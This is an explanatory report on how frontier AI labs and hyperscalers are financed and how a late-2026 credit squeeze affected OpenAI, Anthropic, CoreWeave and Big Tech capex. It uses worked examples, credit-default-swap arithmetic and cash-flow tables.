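# Would a Capital Crunch Slow Frontier AI, or Shift It to Governments and Big Tech?

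## Who pays for frontier AI, and what a capital crunch would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, known as frontier laboratories, develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, while Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The laboratories' largest expense is usually compute, meaning specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the power that runs them. A laboratory needs compute to train a model and more each time someone uses it.

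Customers, outside investors, hyperscalers and, increasingly, governments pay for frontier AI. Outside investors buy shares or lend. The hyperscalers, which build and run the largest computing centers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), mostly use cash from their older businesses. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, these five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in.

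A capital crunch is a sharp fall in the outside money available to AI companies, or a sharp rise in its price. A crunch could stop the development of more capable models, slow it, or only change who pays for it. The outcome depends on who relies on whom for money, which is easiest to see by following a dollar.

### From the investor to the chipmaker

Anthropic sold new shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Falls Over 9% Day After Record IPO* reports that the company received about $91.6 billion from that sale, and that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others bought roughly another $26 billion of shares directly. A further $1.9 billion went to existing shareholders who were selling part of their stakes, not to Anthropic. The company also receives nothing when investors later trade its shares on the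 stock exchange.

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A year earlier, that spending was twice its revenue. Much of it is rent. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the company has take-or-pay contracts, which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, worth at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It also rents from neoclouds, smaller companies that buy AI chips largely with borrowed money and rent them out. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to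 Lambda.

AI companies do not always own the data centers, or even the chips, that they use. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus of TeraWulf, a data-center owner, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. It also describes a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own and borrow against an asset. This vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, owns chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chipmaker, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, so the lenders rely on Broadcom as well as on Anthropic's rent. Hyperscalers use similar structures. Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* cites a $27.2 billion data-center financing by Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl, which keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet.

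The investor's dollar goes to the laboratory, which pays a cloud provider or neocloud, which pays its landlord, its lenders and the chipmaker. But the payments happen in nearly the reverse order. The chipmaker must be paid on delivery, so somebody borrows to pay it, and the laboratory's rent repays the loan over the following years. Andy Wu of Harvard Business School, interviewed in Harvard's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?*, describes neoclouds borrowing now for data centers that they expect somebody else to pay for later. Martina Raveni, a GlobalData analyst quoted by IT-Online, says that the neoclouds' backlog of contracts is not cash, and that they may never build the capacity they have sold if lenders pull back. A crunch can therefore begin with the lenders, even while the laboratory's own investors are still willing to fund it.

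Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments depend on which agreements are counted. Bloomberg puts the total at $417 billion since the end of 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The New York Times puts it at up to $807 billion, according to The Indian Express, by including agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

Some investors in AI labs are also their suppliers and distributors. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion, and both have promised more, subject to conditions. Both also rent compute to Anthropic and sell its models to their own cloud customers for a fee. Together with Microsoft, they brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Critics call such arrangements "circular deals". If one company decides to stop paying, another can lose a customer, a supplier and the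 value of an investment all at once.

### Capex, operating cash flow and free cash flow

Arguments about who could keep paying for frontier AI rely mostly on three accounting terms. Suppose a company called Millbrook Cloud collects $100 million from customers in a year and pays $60 million for wages, power and other running costs. The remaining $40 million is its *operating cash flow*. In the same year it spends $50 million on chips and buildings. This is its *capital expenditure*, or capex, which means spending on things that last. *Free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capex, so Millbrook's is minus $10 million. It has to cover that $10 million by drawing on savings, borrowing, or selling new shares.

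Millbrook can still report a profit. If the chips and buildings last five years, its accountants count only a fifth of their price, $10 million, as an expense this year. Ignoring taxes and older equipment, the company reports a $30 million profit even though its bank balance falls by $10 million.

Alphabet was in this position in the third quarter of 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that its capex reached a record $51.4 billion and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports that operations brought in $42.3 billion and net income was $26.17 billion. A one-off $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine accounted for part of the shortfall, but without it free cash flow would still have been about minus $3.9 billion. Alphabet sold bonds and shares during the quarter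 and ended it with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, enough to sustain negative free cash flow for quite a while.

When a laboratory rents its compute, the chips count as capex for the company that buys them, and the rent is a running cost for the laboratory. Anthropic's own cash flow can therefore look healthy while other companies borrow heavily to equip it. Its reported losses, however, make its finances look worse than they are. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, because notes that investors can swap for shares had become more valuable. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the actual cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion.

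### What people mean by "the bubble bursts"

"Capital crunch" can mean a fall in share prices, a loss of outside funding, or a fall in spending on compute. Millbrook shows why these are different events, though people often argue as if they were one.

If Millbrook's share price halves overnight, its customers still pay it $100 million a year and its running costs are still $60 million, which leaves $40 million. With another $30 million in the bank, it can keep buying $50 million of chips a year for three years without raising money, so the fall in its share price doesn't have to reduce its compute spending during that time.

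Now suppose that lenders and share buyers also turn Millbrook away. It can use up its savings, or it can immediately cut capex from $50 million to $40 million, which it can sustain without outside funding. In the second case, losing all outside funding reduces its spending on compute by a fifth.

The same refusal would hurt a laboratory much more. A hypothetical lab, Alder Labs, collects $50 million a year from customers and spends $100 million, nearly all of it on rented compute. It has $30 million in the bank. A fall in its share price would do no immediate harm, but if nobody would fund it, its savings would run out in a little over seven months, and it would then have to halve its spending or close.

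OpenAI's accounts look more like Alder's than Millbrook's. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing the broadcaster CNBC, gives third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That implies costs of about $21 billion, so living on its revenue alone would mean cutting them by roughly half. (An operating loss is only a rough guide to cash, and OpenAI's savings are surely deeper than Alder's: it raised $122 billion in March 2026.)

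Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the price of an asset as P = F + B, where F is the present value of the cash the asset should earn and B is the bubble, the extra that buyers pay because they expect to resell it for more. When a bubble bursts, B disappears. Millbrook can manage without B because it buys most of its chips with the cash flow that underlies F, but Alder pays half its bills by selling shares at a price that includes B. Wang and Chen also argue that chipmakers, cloud companies, laboratories and start-ups should be assessed separately, since prices can be absurd in one layer and reasonable in the next. When they wrote in May 2026, the valuations that worried them included those of the privately held laboratories.

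Share prices still matter. If a company's share price halves, it must sell twice as many new shares to raise the same sum, which dilutes existing shareholders' stakes. Shareholders may also press managers to spend less. Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, expects a crash to lead "inevitably" to delays and cutbacks in AI investment, and expects a worse crash if borrowed money has funded the boom, because defaults would follow. "Inevitably" seems too strong for a company in Millbrook's position. The market turbulence of autumn 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, as reported in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026), but they fell in response to the higher 2027 spending plans the company had announced the day before, so this is little evidence of how Alphabet responds to a fall.

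Spending can also drop for reasons unrelated to investors. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering capacity. Anyone looking for a capital crunch in the capex figures has to rule out such causes first.

### Halt, slowdown or another payer

"Development" here means training models more capable than the existing ones, not running today's models for customers. After a crunch, development could halt, with nobody training a more capable model for years. It could slow, with laboratories training later or with less compute than they had planned. Or it could continue with a hyperscaler, a parent company or a government paying the bills that investors used to cover. The last two can easily happen together, since a new payer may be willing to fund only a smaller effort.

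On one view, a crash would brake AI, because frontier training needs ever-larger sums that only optimistic investors will supply. On the rival view, a crash would only change who pays, because the chips, the researchers and the demand would outlast any particular funder, and richer companies or states would want them. (Whether a brake would make AI safer is a further question.)

Oliver Wyman's forecast of cutbacks supports the view that a capital crunch would slow frontier AI. Wu's interview partly supports the view that only the payer would change. He regards the model builders and neoclouds as the most exposed and Big Tech as "largely insulated", because Amazon, Microsoft and Google would still have plenty of customers without AI. But a new payer would have to be willing as well as able to fund the laboratories. Wu thinks Big Tech is safe because these companies don't treat the core technology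 as much of a business in itself. If he is right, they have less reason to rescue a laboratory.

### How six laboratories get their money

Google DeepMind and Meta can draw on large advertising businesses. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities, although its free cash flow had turned negative. xAI, which develops Grok, was a separate company until Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. SpaceX's main source of profit is Starlink, a satellite internet service with an operating margin of 45%, according to finanzen.at's *SpaceX’s AI Unit Brought In More Revenue Than Starlink Last Quarter* (2026).

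OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business behind them. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory in the comparison, first took outside money only in June 2026. It raised over $7 billion in that round, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). It was soon raising more (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek raises $15 billion*). According to registry records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, investors in the later round include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the date of the first payment in OpenAI's latest round.

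| Laboratory | Regular source of money | Latest outside money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Advertising and cloud services | $28.7 billion in bonds and $12.4 billion in shares, July–September 2026 | IBTimes UK |
| Meta | Advertising | Seeking up to $95 billion, October 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI (private) | Customers, with investors covering the losses | $15 billion round; first $11 billion in by 6 November 2026 | Interfax-Ukraine, Nairametrics |
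| Anthropic (listed) | Customers and investors | About $91.6 billion from its IPO and $26 billion from direct share sales, November 2026 | NDTV |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Starlink and renting out compute | $86 billion from SpaceX's IPO, June 2026; equipment lease of about $40 billion, October 2026 | NDTV, Hindustan Times |
| DeepSeek (private) | Investors, including its founder | About $15 billion, October 2026 | Bloomberg |

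The rows are not fully independent. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own laboratory, xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramped up, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Google is also a SpaceX customer, at around $920 million a month. In China, DeepSeek's backer Tencent had a free cash flow of minus 69 billion yuan in the same quarter, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. If Anthropic ran short of money and cut its rental payments, SpaceX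 would lose income just when others might be looking to it as an alternative funder.

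## How a funding squeeze reaches AI companies, as seen in autumn 2026

In October 2026 lenders abruptly raised interest rates for AI companies, much more for some than for others. In early November Alphabet sold bonds paying between 3.7% and 5.25% a year, while buyers of CoreWeave's bonds demanded more than 16%, and nearly 18% by the end of the month. Equity investors also became more selective. They put more than $100 billion into Anthropic in November, but OpenAI was still short of a $20 billion fundraising target on 1 December.

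### Why the weakest borrowers pay first

The extra interest on a risky loan has to cover the lender's expected loss, which is roughly the yearly chance of default times the share of the loan that would be lost. Of the two invented companies from earlier, Millbrook Cloud funds itself mostly from its own cash flow, while Alder Labs spends twice what it earns. Suppose lenders give Millbrook a 0.5% chance of defaulting in any year and Alder 10%, and expect to lose 60% of their money if either does. They would need to charge Millbrook an extra 0.3 percentage points a year and Alder an extra 6.

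Then bad news about AI doubles both companies' chances of default. On a new $100 million loan, Millbrook pays $300,000 a year more than before the news, and Alder pays $6 million more. Alder was already losing money, so the added interest makes its default even more likely, and lenders raise its rate again.

Bond prices moved roughly this way in November. Rating agencies grade borrowers from AAA downwards. BBB- and better count as investment grade, while BB, B and CCC are progressively weaker levels of "junk". *US-Unternehmensanleihen* (2026), an article on the German finance site AktienCheck, gives the extra yield investors wanted over US government bonds. In the week to 20 November, it rose by 91 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for CCC companies, 63 for B, 39 for BB and only 10 for investment grade. That left CCC companies at 1,174 basis points and investment-grade companies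 at 96.

In percentage terms, the CCC premium grew less than the B and BB premiums, by about 8% compared with about 20%. But companies pay interest in dollars, and in dollars the weakest borrowers clearly fared worst. A week later, the CCC premium passed 1,200 basis points while investment-grade borrowers remained fairly comfortable, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026).

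Those figures cover US companies of all kinds, and AI borrowers seem to have paid more. *US-Unternehmensanleihen* quotes Robert Cohen of the bond investor DoubleLine Capital as saying that the bonds of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft traded like those of BBB companies, although he puts all three at AA. He also said that SpaceX's bonds traded like junk bonds despite their investment-grade rating.

The new price of borrowing doesn't affect a company until it needs new money, because the interest on fixed-rate bonds it has already sold stays the same. CoreWeave will need more soon. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on capex and had operating cash flow of $5.6 billion, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). That is a gap of $2 billion a month. Earlier in the year it sold bonds paying 9.75%. Borrowing $10 billion at that rate would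 cost $975 million a year, compared with almost $1.8 billion at 17.9%. CoreWeave's net interest bill for the third quarter was already $846 million, about four times its operating income.

Stronger companies could still borrow. *Alphabet Anleihe* (2026), also from AktienCheck, compares three bond sales in the first week of November:

- Alphabet, which S&P rates AA+, borrowed €6 billion at 0.71 to 1.67 percentage points above German government bonds. Investors had ordered more than €17 billion.
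- Meta, at AA-, borrowed €9 billion and paid about 1.4 times Alphabet's premium.
- Oracle, at BBB-, one step above junk, borrowed $10 billion at 2.4 to 3.35 points above US government bonds, with interest of 7% to 8.65%.

The comparison is rough because the currencies and benchmarks differ. All three companies still got their money, and so far the squeeze has only made it more expensive for them.

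### From mid-October to late November

AI companies had relied on capital markets for funding for months before the funding squeeze started. By 22 July, the five hyperscalers had raised nearly $302 billion from bonds and new shares, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026).

The break came at CoreWeave on 13 October, when sellers pushed the yield on its bonds to 15%, and by the next day its 2032 bonds had fallen from 100 cents on the dollar to 75, according to Protos. On 15 October Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported record prices for insuring US technology debt, with particular strain on data centers that depend on future revenue. CoreWeave's shares lost 25% in a week. Its managers replied that its $104 billion of future contracted revenue was enough to cover its debt commitments. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave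 Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) points out that part of that revenue depends on CoreWeave having the capacity and delivering the service.

Alphabet's shares fell at the end of October after it announced higher spending plans, and November was worse for nearly all AI companies. On 6 November, *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026) reports, insurance against default was priced at about 1,155 basis points a year for CoreWeave and 298 for Oracle. By 25 November, those prices had risen by 159 and 58 basis points. Some investors also expected tougher AI regulation and more obstacles to building data centers after the Democrats won the midterm elections, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

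Share and debt markets then briefly moved in opposite directions. On 23 November, the board of the chipmaker Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang, the chief executive, who had left the company. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% that day. But two days later the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt reached a record, as it did for CoreWeave, Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX, according to Eastmoney's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026).

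Lenders had reason to be less pleased than shareholders, because under Huang, Nvidia had helped finance its own customers. Shareholders had welcomed this as a source of growth, but investors quoted by Westbrook and Shankar in *Le retour de Jensen Huang n'apporte guère de répit aux titres* considered it a risk for anyone holding the debt. One of them, the hedge fund founder Alberto Gallo, thought that AI credit in general had held up well since October, and that the bonds still falling were the riskiest data-center bonds, from companies at the edge of the industry.

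### What the insurance prices imply

This insurance is called a credit default swap. The buyer pays a regular fee, and if the borrower defaults, the seller covers the loss on the insured bonds. At a price of 1,314 basis points, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt costs $1.314 million a year.

The lender's sum from the Millbrook example also works backwards. If the price only just covers expected losses, then

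yearly hazard = spread / (1 − recovery)

Here the hazard is the yearly rate at which a company that has survived so far defaults, the spread is the yearly price, and recovery is the share of their money that creditors get back, usually assumed to be 40%. For CoreWeave the hazard is 13.14% / 0.6, or about 22% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving five years is e^(−5 × 0.219), or about 33%, which implies a 67% chance of default. Westbrook and Shankar report 68%.

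*KI-Schulden* (2026), from AktienCheck, sets out prices for four companies. The two right-hand columns apply the same formula, with 40% recovery throughout.

| Borrower | Price (basis points a year) | Date in November 2026 | Implied yearly hazard | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | 25 | 22% | 67% |
| SoftBank | 501 | 25 | 8% | 34% |
| Oracle | 356 | 25 | 6% | 26% |
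| Alphabet | 93.7 | 20 | 1.6% | 8% |

SoftBank is a Japanese technology investor and a backer of OpenAI. Its price was the highest since October 2022.

Reports disagree about the cost of insuring Alphabet's bonds. Omni's *AI-oron driver upp priset på kreditskydd*, a Swedish summary of the Reuters report, puts it at about $3.66 per $100, which would make Alphabet a worse risk than Oracle. This is almost certainly a mix-up, because Westbrook and Shankar give $3.56 per $100 as Oracle's price and no figure for Alphabet. The 93.7 figure for Alphabet comes second-hand from the data provider ICE and fits the company's cheap borrowing earlier in the month. Alphabet's price was probably a little higher by 24 and 25 November, when it set new records.

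The probabilities in the last column overstate the risk of default. Sellers of insurance want to be paid for bearing risk as well as for the losses they expect, and the formula counts that extra payment as a higher probability of default. Alphabet's 8% chance of default within five years, for example, is hard to believe given its cash reserves. Eastmoney notes that implied probabilities are usually well above actual default rates. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) made a similar point in March, that wider spreads reflect a demand for more compensation and don't mean that default is imminent.

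The implied chance of default also depends heavily on the recovery assumption. The same price would imply a 56% chance of default if CoreWeave's creditors recovered 20% of their money, and an 81% chance if they recovered 60%. *KI-Schulden* warns that few people trade swaps on a single company, so a handful of deals can move the price. According to ICE data cited by Eastmoney, CoreWeave's swap reached 1,534 basis points at one point on 25 November, a price that implies about a 72% chance of default.

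Some buyers of credit default swaps care less about the named company than about hedging or betting against the whole AI boom. Traders were using Oracle's swaps this way in November 2025, by which time the price had tripled to 111 basis points, according to Treasury & Risk's *Boom in Oracle CDS Market Shows Investors Want Hedge Against AI Crash* (2025). Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025) suggested a more ordinary reason for the busy trading, that investors had bought more AI debt and so had more to insure.

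In late November, Polymarket bettors put the odds of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%, while the swaps implied about a 60% chance of default over five years, according to Protos. The shorter period explains part of the gap. If the risk of default is constant over time, 60% over five years is about 43% by the end of 2029. A company can also default without going bankrupt, for example by missing a payment. Polymarket bettors also gave OpenAI and Anthropic a 9% chance each of bankruptcy by 2027. The two companies' losses are so different that the equal odds suggest bettors had not examined them closely.

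The order of the four prices is more reliable than the probabilities. Whatever the true odds of default, CoreWeave would have to pay far more than Oracle to borrow, and Oracle far more than Alphabet.

### OpenAI's smaller round

In September 2026 OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 30 October it was seeking about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). By 12 November it had raised $15 billion of that, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

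On 1 December OpenAI's funding round was still open, and the company had given investors more time to join. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) relays the Financial Times' account, which is based on six people familiar with the matter. Advisers also said wealthy private clients had shown an unprecedented lack of interest, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

That is a real change for a company that used to beat its fundraising targets. Even so, investors who joined in November accepted a valuation nearly 50% higher than that of OpenAI's March round, which was $852 billion according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار* (2026).

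Even a small shortfall matters to OpenAI because its losses are so large. Exame reports an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, including shares given to staff as pay. The adjusted loss of $10.9 billion mentioned earlier presumably excludes those shares and is probably closer to the cash OpenAI used. At that rate, the $10 billion that OpenAI dropped from its target would cover about three months of losses, and a full $20 billion would cover five or six. OpenAI isn't relying on this round alone, since its March round was far larger.

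Borrowing is the obvious alternative, and OpenAI plans to try it. But none of the big agencies has given it a credit rating, so lenders would have to assess the risk themselves, which could make loans more expensive. Lenders were already nervous about AI debt in November 2026.

OpenAI's delayed listing is weaker evidence of a squeeze than it looks. The company filed for an IPO in June and hoped to list in 2026, but now aims for the first half of 2027. TechCentral.ie attributes the delay to Anthropic's flotation in November. But *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI had already put off its listing until 2027 at the earliest, when its finance chief told employees not to worry if Anthropic went first. The October squeeze can't have caused a decision made in August, though it may make a further delay more likely.

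OpenAI answered doubts about its finances with growth figures that need careful reading. It expects to book revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027. It also said that its annualized revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. An annualized figure, or run rate, scales the revenue of a short recent period up to a full year. If a company takes in $1 million in January and 10% more in each following month, it can advertise a run rate of about $34 million in December, though it has booked only about $21 million over the year. Both figures are accurate, but only the $21 million was available to pay that year's bills.

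OpenAI's difficulties also affect other companies. It accounts for about half of Oracle's order backlog, according to Business Insider Japan's *オラクルのCDS過去最高、OpenAI依存と電力不足で財務リスク顕在化*, so anyone insuring Oracle's debt is partly insuring against OpenAI running out of money. Business Insider Japan also mentions an Oracle data center in New Mexico that still has no power supply. SoftBank, which people close to the talks expect to join OpenAI's funding round, is under pressure too. Its shares fell by nearly 40% in the first 25 days of November.

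### Anthropic's larger one

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in the same month and raised more than $100 billion, according to the Financial Times, five times what OpenAI was seeking. That figure probably combines the public offering with some or all of the shares that Google and others bought directly. Investors had a clear reason to treat the two companies differently, since Anthropic's operating loss in the latest quarter was $567 million, according to Exame, and OpenAI's was about 24 times as large.

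The squeeze still lowered Anthropic's valuation. It listed at $1.5 trillion, when early expectations had been about $2 trillion. To raise $100 billion, a company has to sell about 6.7% of itself at the lower valuation, compared with 5% at the higher one.

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at the offering have since lost money. The shares fell by more than 9% the day after the offering, NDTV reported. On 25 November they dropped another 5.6% before the market opened and were well below the $83 offer price, according to Reuters. Around 1 December the company was worth about $1.4 trillion. The fall doesn't reduce the cash Anthropic has already raised, but OpenAI now has to persuade its own investors while a healthier rival trades below its offer price.

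### What fund managers expected

In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, PYMNTS reports. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. The managers also made their biggest monthly cut in technology holdings since 2006.

The survey is better evidence of investors' mood than of the hyperscalers' plans. These managers own the companies' shares, so their wish for less spending could help cause a cut. But their prediction would come true if just one company announced a cut, even for reasons other than money. Microsoft, for example, had trimmed its forecast in October because of late deliveries. PYMNTS also surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July, before the squeeze began, and found none who planned to cut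 their AI budgets.

### Had anyone cut back by December?

As of early December 2026, no frontier laboratory or neocloud is known to have cut its computing, hiring or training because it was short of money. But raising money became harder and more expensive. OpenAI lowered its target and its valuation. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 fell to about 74 cents on the dollar, and those of Edged Compute, a smaller data-center company, yielded about 13%. Shares of the neoclouds Nebius and IREN fell along with CoreWeave's.

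CoreWeave executives and directors sold about $740 million of the company's shares between June and mid-October, according to Protos. But co-founder Brian Venturo has since bought $30 million of its bonds and says he will hold them until October 2031, according to *KI-Schulden*.

The lack of reported cuts is only weak evidence that the squeeze was harmless. The squeeze had lasted less than two months, and companies order chips and lease buildings long before they use them, so spending in November mostly reflected decisions made before October. A company that is raising money also has a strong reason not to disclose cuts, and OpenAI, as a private company, publishes much less than Anthropic now must.

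A funding squeeze should show up first in places like CoreWeave's fourth-quarter accounts. Before it reported its third-quarter results, the company planned to spend $35 billion to $39 billion on capex in 2026, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe*. It had spent $23.6 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend another $11.4 billion to $15.4 billion in the fourth quarter, well above its average of about $7.9 billion a quarter so far this year. A large shortfall would suggest that lenders had started to limit what it could build, unless late chips or missing power connections had caused it.

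## How far Big Tech could pay from its own cash flow

At their latest rate of spending, the five hyperscalers could pay for roughly three-quarters of their capex without outside money. That amount would still be about 60% more than they spent a year earlier. Microsoft wouldn't have to cut its capex at all, while Amazon and Oracle would have to cut theirs by more than 40%. The share the companies can cover is falling because their capex is growing much faster than the cash their businesses bring in.

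Capex is only a rough measure of spending on frontier AI. Companies don't consistently disclose how much of their capex goes to AI, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Amazon's capex includes robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Capex also leaves out computing power that hyperscalers rent from others. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, warned in October that relying on outside capacity could squeeze the company's profit margins, according to Arab 48's *"ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026).

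### The latest quarter, company by company

Press reports often compare free cash flow over different periods. IT-Online, for example, compares Alphabet's minus $4.8 billion over nine months with Microsoft's plus $18.6 billion over three. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, minus $61.8 billion over nine and about minus $34 billion over three. These figures are compatible because the twelve months include the last quarter of 2025, and Amazon takes in a lot of cash at the end of each year.

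The table below covers July to September 2026, except for Oracle, whose quarter ran from June to August. PYMNTS compiled the totals from the companies' filings. Meta (2026) published all three of its figures. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) gives Alphabet's capex and free cash flow, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026) gives Amazon's capex.

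| Company | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 80, with Oracle | about 67, with Oracle | 18.6 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Amazon | about 44 | 77.3 | about −34 |
| Oracle | counted with Microsoft | counted with Microsoft | −5.4 |
| All five | 198.6 | 230.4 | −31.8 |

The approximate figures come from subtracting the known figures from the totals. They could be off by a billion or two, because Meta counts some lease repayments as capex and Amazon deducts incentives it receives. Microsoft's headline capex for the quarter was $45.2 billion, but that probably includes equipment on long leases that it hasn't paid for yet, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of cash in and cash out. Oracle's figures are clearer for its full fiscal year to May 2026, when it spent $55.7 billion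 on capex and its operations brought in $32 billion.

Globes (2026), citing a Reuters analysis, reports that the five companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by $14 billion in the first nine months of 2026 ($556.9 billion against $542.9 billion). This was the first such deficit in records going back to 2011, and it followed a surplus of $143.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The deficit in the latest quarter was $31.8 billion, so the five must have had a surplus of about $18 billion in the first half of the year.

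It's hard to tell how much of the latest quarter's gap will last. According to IT-Online's figures, Amazon had spent $175.7 billion by the end of September, so its $220 billion plan for 2026 leaves about $44 billion for the fourth quarter, a little over half of what it spent in the third. Alphabet, by contrast, has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). If its operations bring in $42.3 billion again, its deficit will grow from $9 billion to between $21 billion and $31 billion.

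### If outside money stopped

If these five companies could not borrow or sell new shares, and left their savings alone, they could spend only the cash from their operations. That was $198.6 billion in the latest quarter, so they would have to cut capex by about 14%, from $230.4 billion. They would still be spending 88% more than a year earlier, when capex was $105.8 billion, according to PYMNTS.

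This estimate is too generous because it treats the five companies as one. Microsoft has no reason to give its $18.6 billion surplus to Amazon. If Microsoft keeps it, the other four have to close a $50.4 billion gap themselves, and total capex falls to $180 billion. Meta would have to cut its spending by 6%, Alphabet by 18% and Amazon by about 44%. Oracle would have had to cut its spending by about 43% in its last fiscal year.

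Shareholders also expect payments. Microsoft paid out $10.2 billion in dividends and share buybacks during the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Globes reports that the five companies paid out 9.3% of their operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, they would have paid about $18 billion in the latest quarter. Microsoft can cover its share from its surplus, but the other four companies' payouts, about $8 billion, would have to come out of capex.

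| Assumption | Capex in the quarter | Cut | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money available, as happened | $230.4 billion | none | +118% |
| The five pool their cash | $198.6 billion | 14% | +88% |
| Each company pays its own bills | $180 billion | 22% | +70% |
| Each pays its own bills and its shareholders | about $172 billion | 25% | +62% |

A board can suspend dividends, so the last row isn't a hard limit. But the companies have already made the easiest cuts to shareholder payouts. A year earlier they paid shareholders about $115 billion over nine months, or 27.4% of their operating cash flow, compared with about $50 billion now. Buybacks fell by 83%, and Alphabet and Meta made none. The table also leaves out the cash a company would need to repay maturing bonds if it couldn't sell new ones.

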